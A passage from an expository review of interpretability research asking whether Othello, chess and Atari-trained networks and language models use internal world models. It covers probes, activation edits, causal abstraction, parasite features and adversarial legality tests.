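Othello-GPT still uses its internal board late in a game, since edits after the 30th move reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Simple shortcuts may often work at that stage, because most squares are full and the remaining ones are more likely to be legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms for finding legal moves, or that it computes a rough answer in early layers and uses the board to correct it later.

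Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, looked for the board in smaller networks. Even a network with one layer and one attention head (the component that gathers information from earlier moves) predicted legal moves about 95 percent of the time. To test whether the network used the board, they continued the same game with two alternative next moves. After one of these moves, they replaced the encoded board with the one the other move would have produced. If the network used the board, its predictions should have shifted toward those it made after the other move.

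In the one-layer networks, the edits had little effect, although linear probes could decode the board with about 91 percent accuracy. Ravichander and colleagues had found the same gap in language tasks between what a probe can decode and what a network uses. However, a probe with 91 percent accuracy gets about six of the 64 squares wrong, so the encoded board was far from perfect. A one-layer network also has no further layer that could work out new moves from an edited board. A network with four layers and one head responded to the edits much as the eight-layer network did.

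In the eight-layer network, linear probes were 99.5 percent accurate on the last two layers, but editing the board there did not change the network's predictions. Edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board in the middle layers and chooses its moves from that version, so the later copy no longer matters. A researcher who had edited only the last two layers would have wrongly concluded that the network ignores the board.

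### A retest without board probes

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) were concerned that the earlier results might be an artefact of probing. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. When trained on all the random games, each model made illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent.

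Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with one another instead of probing for the board. They learned a linear map from one model's activations to another's, then measured how closely the mapped activations matched the direction of the real ones. One version of the method learned the map from matching positions in the same games, and the other had no matched pairs. Across seven pairs of models, average similarity ranged from 69 to 93 percent with matched positions and from 73 to 97 percent without them. They also found that the squares with the most similar internal vectors tended to be next to each other on the board.

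Yuan and Søgaard consider the similarity between their models' activations much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided. But two models could have similar activations because they processed the same moves, without either encoding which discs are black. The models had also trained on only 20,000 games, and after that much training on random games they still made illegal moves 27 to 38 percent of the time. Similarity between models that break the rules this often can't show that they share an accurate board. Yuan and Søgaard also didn't edit any activations, so their results provide little evidence about whether the models use a board representation to choose moves.

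### How precise the edits are

An edit to one square is informative only if it changes that square and leaves the others alone. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for changing the probe's answers on other squares, but it did not clearly help. The network made 0.22 errors per case in this test without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on the penalty's weight. Counting errors in the predicted moves can also miss accidental changes to distant squares, because those changes may not affect any legal move.

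Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, developed a way to measure this. In a sentence such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", the verb depends on the number of "boy" and not of "keys". They edited BERT's encoding of the subject's number and then used separate probes, trained on different data, to check both nouns. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed its target:

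completeness = 1 − *d*(probe's answer after the edit, intended answer)

Here *d* is the distance between two sets of probabilities, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. Specificity measures how far the edit left the other noun alone:

specificity = 1 − *d*(answer about the other noun before, answer after) / *m*

where *m* is the largest change possible. They combine the two into a reliability score, the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. Doing nothing at all would be perfectly specific, for example, but would score zero. In BERT's last layer, the best settings of each method gave these results:

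| Type of edit | Method | Completeness | Specificity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a new value, linear probe | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Set a new value, gradient steps on a nonlinear probe | FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| | AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| | PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Remove the property | INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| | RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

With every method, stronger edits were more complete but less specific. Gradient edits were the most reliable in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three. Canby and colleagues make a stronger claim in the abstract of their December 2025 version, where they write that nonlinear edits are "almost always" more reliable.

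INLP, the removal method that Elazar and colleagues used, deletes the direction that linear probes find for a property. AlterRep uses the same probes but pushes the activation to the other side of their dividing line. Canby and colleagues suspect that removal scores badly because it creates an activation that no input could produce. For example, every English subject is singular or plural, so no sentence would produce an activation with number removed. Removal's bad scores also suggest that it may be incomplete. If removing a property barely hurts the network's performance, that is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the property.

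Li and colleagues used gradient edits, a type of edit that had high completeness but low specificity in BERT's last layer. Their edits may still have left other squares intact, since BERT is a different network and Li and colleagues edited several layers. But the low specificity in BERT makes the simpler edits of Nanda and colleagues a valuable check. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that a newer method has perfect completeness and mostly higher reliability than AlterRep and two gradient methods on two more recent language models. All these scores come from probes, so they measure what a probe can detect after an edit, which may differ from what the network's next layer uses.

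### Game simulators and language models

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) applied the same tools to IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks built as world models that learn to predict the next screen of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, linear probes on IRIS explained 85 percent of the variation in the ball's horizontal position and over 99.9 percent in the paddle's. The ball result is more interesting because a linear probe on the raw pixels also found the paddle almost perfectly but failed completely on the ball.

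Zhang then pushed the activations of IRIS's fifth layer along the probe's direction for each property. Bigger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this to confirm that the network uses the encoded properties. But the correlation shows only how much the predictions changed, not whether a push towards "ball further right" made IRIS predict a ball further to the right. Almost any growing disturbance might produce a similar correlation, and Zhang reports no comparison with pushes in random directions. The Othello edits are much stronger evidence, because the rules specify which moves should appear and which should vanish.

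Pretrained language models are harder to test in this way, because ordinary text has no complete, agreed list of facts like the state of a board. *PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to short conversations about, for example, whether someone had left oranges in the garage, such as turning "he didn't" into "he did", and asked models yes-or-no questions about the result. On the 500 hand-edited conversations, none of the ten models answered both the original and all its altered versions correctly more than 49 percent of the time. The models were GPT-3.5 and open models with up to 16 billion parameters, all several generations behind today's best.

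Vashistha and colleagues copied activations from the altered conversation into a run on the original and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. They also switched off part of one layer at a time, calling the layer useful if accuracy fell and harmful if it rose. They did not train a probe to decode the oranges' location or edit that location inside the network. Their method can identify layers that affect the answer, but a useful layer might track where the oranges are or just help process the question.

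## How an intervention can succeed without a world model

The Othello edits changed the predicted moves as the game's rules require, which is better evidence than a probe alone can give. But an edit can also succeed when the network has no world model. The method researchers use to find the edit may create a link between a property and the output that the network itself never uses. Or the network may use the encoded state, but only through a collection of separate rules that fails in unfamiliar situations.

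### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers know every weight of a network and every step of its arithmetic, but lack a simple algorithm that faithfully describes what those steps achieve. Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm does this. Roughly, each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network, and changing the variable must have the same effect as changing that part.

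A single swap shows how researchers test this. Suppose a network receives four items and must answer "yes" if both the left pair and the right pair match, or if neither does. One possible algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches, stores the result and then compares it with the right pair. Researchers pick two inputs, a base and a source, and insert the stored result from the source into the base:

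| | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base: A A B C** | yes | no | no |
| **Source: D E F F** | no | yes | no |
| **Base with the source's left result** | no | no | yes |

The algorithm now outputs "yes", although it outputs "no" for both original inputs. Researchers then use activation patching to make the same swap in the network, copying in the part of the source activation that supposedly holds the left result. If the network also outputs "yes", it matches the algorithm on this swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test swaps on which the two outputs match.

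A network may spread the left result across many numbers that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search therefore learns an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rearranges the activation so that the result occupies a fixed block of coordinates. If *b* and *s* are the base and source activations, the swap is

*b*′ = φ⁻¹(φ(*b*) with one block copied from φ(*s*))

The network's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the map φ until the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's. Training therefore fits the map to the same outputs that later serve as evidence.

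### Maps that fit any network

The original method allows only rotations of the activation, which are linear, but the theory itself sets no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit, researchers can match any network perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
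- No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof resembles the argument about probes that Tiago Pimentel, a coauthor of the paper, made with other colleagues in 2020. If each input produces a different activation, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table, supplying an activation for each swap that leads to the required answer.

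The maps succeeded even with networks that could not do the task. The experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. These models had learned nothing, so their match with the algorithm must have come from the maps.

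Nonlinear maps also undid an apparent finding about where a network stores its variables. In a small network trained on the matching-pairs task, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer than in the first two. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was almost perfect in all three.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In the matching-pairs task, one algorithm, which copies the first item, stayed at about 50 percent accuracy with every kind of map, probably because even the nonlinear map was too small. In the sentence task, the maps generalised to new sentences but failed when the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data.

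Simpler maps also depended more on what the network had learned. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to master the sentence task after about 3,000 training steps. A nonlinear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding that the model encodes the variable linearly, though they find that conclusion tempting. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too. This is the old dispute over how powerful a probe should be, and running the same map on a network with random weights is again a useful check.

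### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that restricting researchers to linear maps doesn't remove the problem. They imagine adding one neuron to a language model that handles English grammar well. The neuron is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. The same layer has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

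Researchers could now "discover" that gender controls the verb's number. Suppose that the activation's position along the number direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and that they swap "the woman" into a sentence about "the man". Both subjects are singular, but the gender neuron differs by 2. A linear map can read the difference from the gender neuron and write it along the number direction:

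*b*′ = *b* + (*r* · (*s* − *b*)) *w*

The map reads from direction *r* and writes along direction *w*. If *w* includes the number direction at full strength, the position moves from −1 to +1, and the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The swap works every time, even though the model never uses the gender neuron.

A rotation is more constrained because it must read and write along the same direction. If that direction lies halfway between gender and number, the swap moves the position only from −1 to 0, which is the borderline. A rotation would also work if the gap between the genders were larger. The paper proves versions of the result for both kinds of map, with stricter conditions for rotations. It uses the term "parasite feature" for such a link between a direction that separates inputs and an unrelated direction that steers outputs.

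Real models have no added neurons, but their activations encode a lot of information that a given task doesn't need. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps to make masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones, a rule that English doesn't have. Their maps were rotations followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. On the language model Qwen2-1.5b, the best map shifted the odds between the two verb forms about 17-fold in the intended direction, compared with about 8-fold for the best pure rotation. On GPT-2 Medium, both kinds shifted the odds about 12-fold. Rotations may therefore find parasite features too, though the paper doesn't settle this.

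The addition experiment is more worrying because it concerns a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for this, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find such a variable using rotations. The slightly more flexible maps appeared to find it, but they could also make the carry shift the answer by any other amount from 1 to 9 with at least 96.6 percent accuracy, even though no sensible method of addition needs such a carry.

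Removing the two coordinates that the map used for the carry lowered Llama's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1 percent. This suggests Llama hardly depends on the carry coordinates, though models sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama may also represent the carry in some nonlinear way that the map did not capture.

*Parasite Features* recounts an older dispute about a similar case. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues warned of an "interpretability illusion", in which a swap combines one direction that separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output with another that affects the output but is normally dormant. They considered the result unfaithful because it relies on a part of the activation that the rest of the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly in directions that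 later layers ignore, so relying on them isn't wrong in itself.

The reply is persuasive when the two directions concern the same property, but it doesn't justify the claim that gender controls the verb's number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue that the mistake is joining two directions that are causally unrelated in the model, though they admit that "causally unrelated" is hard to define inside a network. We know from grammar that gender and verb number are unrelated, but a carry and a tens digit are related, so researchers need further tests for them, such as the shifts by other amounts.

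### How far this applies to Othello-GPT

Neither paper tested Othello-GPT, so applying their results to it is an inference. The main difference is that alignment maps are trained on the desired outputs, whereas the Othello probes were trained only on the state of the board. With such probes, a parasite feature could arise only by accident. *Parasite Features* speculates that this could happen with linear probes.

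Such an accident is unlikely to explain the Othello results. The verb experiment only had to push the network towards one of two outcomes. An Othello edit must add some predicted moves, remove others and leave the rest alone, and the right changes depend on the other discs. The edits produced the right changes for many squares, and even on boards that can't occur in legal play. The researchers could choose which layers to edit and how strongly, but those few settings could hardly encode the rules of Othello.

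This reasoning supports the claim that Othello-GPT uses its board, but not every stronger claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an intervention shows that changing the activation changes the output, on average, under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that this is the only mechanism, that the network needs it, or that the effect will carry over to other inputs. A direction that steers behaviour is a "control handle". To show that the network represents the concept, researchers would also want the direction to work on different kinds of data, leave other properties alone and combine properly with the rest of the computation.

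The Othello edits meet part of this higher standard, since they worked even on boards that no legal game can produce and combined correctly with the unedited squares. But each test covered only one move, so the results don't show that the network keeps a consistent board through every legal game.

### Chess networks that break the rules

Tests of whole sequences address that stronger claim. Vafa and colleagues require a network to treat all sequences that lead to the same state alike, and they found that generative models failed their tests. Those tests count a continuation as allowed by the network if its probability is above a cut-off. Balogh and Jelasity avoid the cut-off by looking for single counterexamples, legal games after which the network's top prediction breaks the rules.

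They trained 24 chess networks, four on each of six datasets. Each network had 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. Three datasets contained random legal games, and three contained games played by people or chess programs. For each dataset, two networks learned to predict the next move in the game, and two learned to predict all the legal moves. In each pair, they trained one network jointly with a linear probe for the board. On ordinary test games, the share of moves that were legal ranged from 94.65 to 99.98 percent across the networks.

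An opponent then played White against each network, starting from 1,000 openings of ten moves from its training data. The opponent made only legal moves and won if the network replied with an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. The strongest opponent tried every legal move and chose the one after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. For networks that trained only to predict the next move of random games, the opponents' success rates in percent were:

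| How White chooses moves | 500,000 games | 2 million games | 10 million games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply most likely | 99.6 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| At random | 95.4 | 85.4 | 67.3 |
| Picks the move the network finds least likely | 94.6 | 84.1 | 51.6 |
| Makes the board probe's error largest | 88.6 | 77.9 | 54.1 |
| Picks the move the network finds most likely | 41.9 | 40.8 | 17.2 |

None of the 24 networks was sound. Those trained to predict the next move in large collections of real games looked the safest. The strongest opponent succeeded in just under 40 percent of games against the network trained on 16 million games from the website Lichess, but in 86.4 percent when play began with 60 random legal moves. Staying close to familiar games had apparently protected the network. A further 24 networks based on the Llama design gave similar results.

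The success rates need careful interpretation. The strongest opponent forced the network in the last column of the table into an illegal move in 44.5 percent of games and a false ending in 50.2 percent. Many networks also collapsed once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity see this as a sign that the networks have no abstract board that is independent of the game's length. But the networks use the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and the vectors for later positions were never trained. The collapse may therefore have nothing to do with how the networks represent the board.

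An illegal move also doesn't show that the encoded board is wrong. Balogh and Jelasity treat an error as clearly due to a wrong board only when the network tries to move from an empty square or move an opponent's piece. Some of the most common errors were different, such as moving a piece that can't legally move. A network could make these errors if it encoded the board accurately but the rules imperfectly.

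### Does the chess board play any part?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude from several results that in most of their networks, the board the probe finds has no causal role in choosing moves. As the table shows, an opponent that confused the probe was less successful at forcing illegal moves than one that played at random. Training a network together with a probe made the probe almost perfect on the larger datasets but barely improved the network's play. When the opponent that confused the probe forced an illegal move, that move was seldom legal on the probe's mistaken board (in only 2 to 19 percent of cases for the networks trained on the three largest datasets).

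For each network, Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients, one showing how the activation would have to change to reduce the probe's error and the other showing how it would have to change to reduce the error in the predicted move. The gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine between 0 and 0.034, where 1 would mean the same direction. From this they infer that the two tasks rely on separate parts of the activation.

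This evidence is weaker than it looks. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 1/√768, or 0.036, of zero, so one would expect nearly perpendicular gradients unless the two tasks overlapped strongly. A gradient also shows how to correct an error, which isn't the same as showing what information the network used.

A bigger problem is that the probe read only the last layer. Hazineh and colleagues found that board edits in the eight-layer Othello network worked in the middle layers but not in the last two, where the board was still decodable. If the chess networks work the same way, a probe on the last layer would find a copy of the board that the network no longer uses, which would explain all the results above. Balogh and Jelasity didn't edit the board in any layer. Their experiments make it doubtful that the board in the last layer matters, but don't show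 whether the networks use the board in an earlier layer.

### A bag of heuristics

A network can also use its board without computing it by any neat procedure. In 2024, student researchers in a training programme run by Neel Nanda published "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", a blog post that Melanie Mitchell describes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. The students found single neurons that seemed to follow very specific rules. One marked b4, c4 and d4 as "yours" if a4 had just been played and b4 and c4 were occupied. Another marked b4 as empty if it did not come before a4 in the list of moves. Such rules are sometimes wrong and can contradict one another, but together they almost always produce the right board.

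Mitchell was not impressed by the original Othello probes, because a nonlinear probe might have computed the board state on its own. The linear probes of Nanda and colleagues changed her mind, and she and her collaborators tried and failed to refute that work. She accepts that Othello-GPT's board encoding affects its moves, but doubts that it is an abstract model that is easy to use and adapts to new situations. If the students are right, she writes, the network is more like Ptolemy's system of epicycles than a modern orrery, because it gives mostly accurate predictions but couldn't adapt to, say, a ten-by-ten board. She concludes that there is not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models.

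One reply is that many local rules can together compute a board. A textbook Othello program, for example, checks one line of squares at a time. The edits are evidence about whether later layers use the board, which is a separate question from how the network computes it. The ten-by-ten board is also an unfair test, since Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares and so could not receive moves on them.

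The students' findings bear on whether the network's board stays consistent. Some of the rules they found depend on which move came last, so the sequences d3, c3, c4 and c4, c3, d3 would trigger different rules even though they lead to the same position. A large collection of approximate rules may produce the same board from either order of moves in nearly every game but fail in a rare one, and edits to ordinary positions would be unlikely to reveal the failure.
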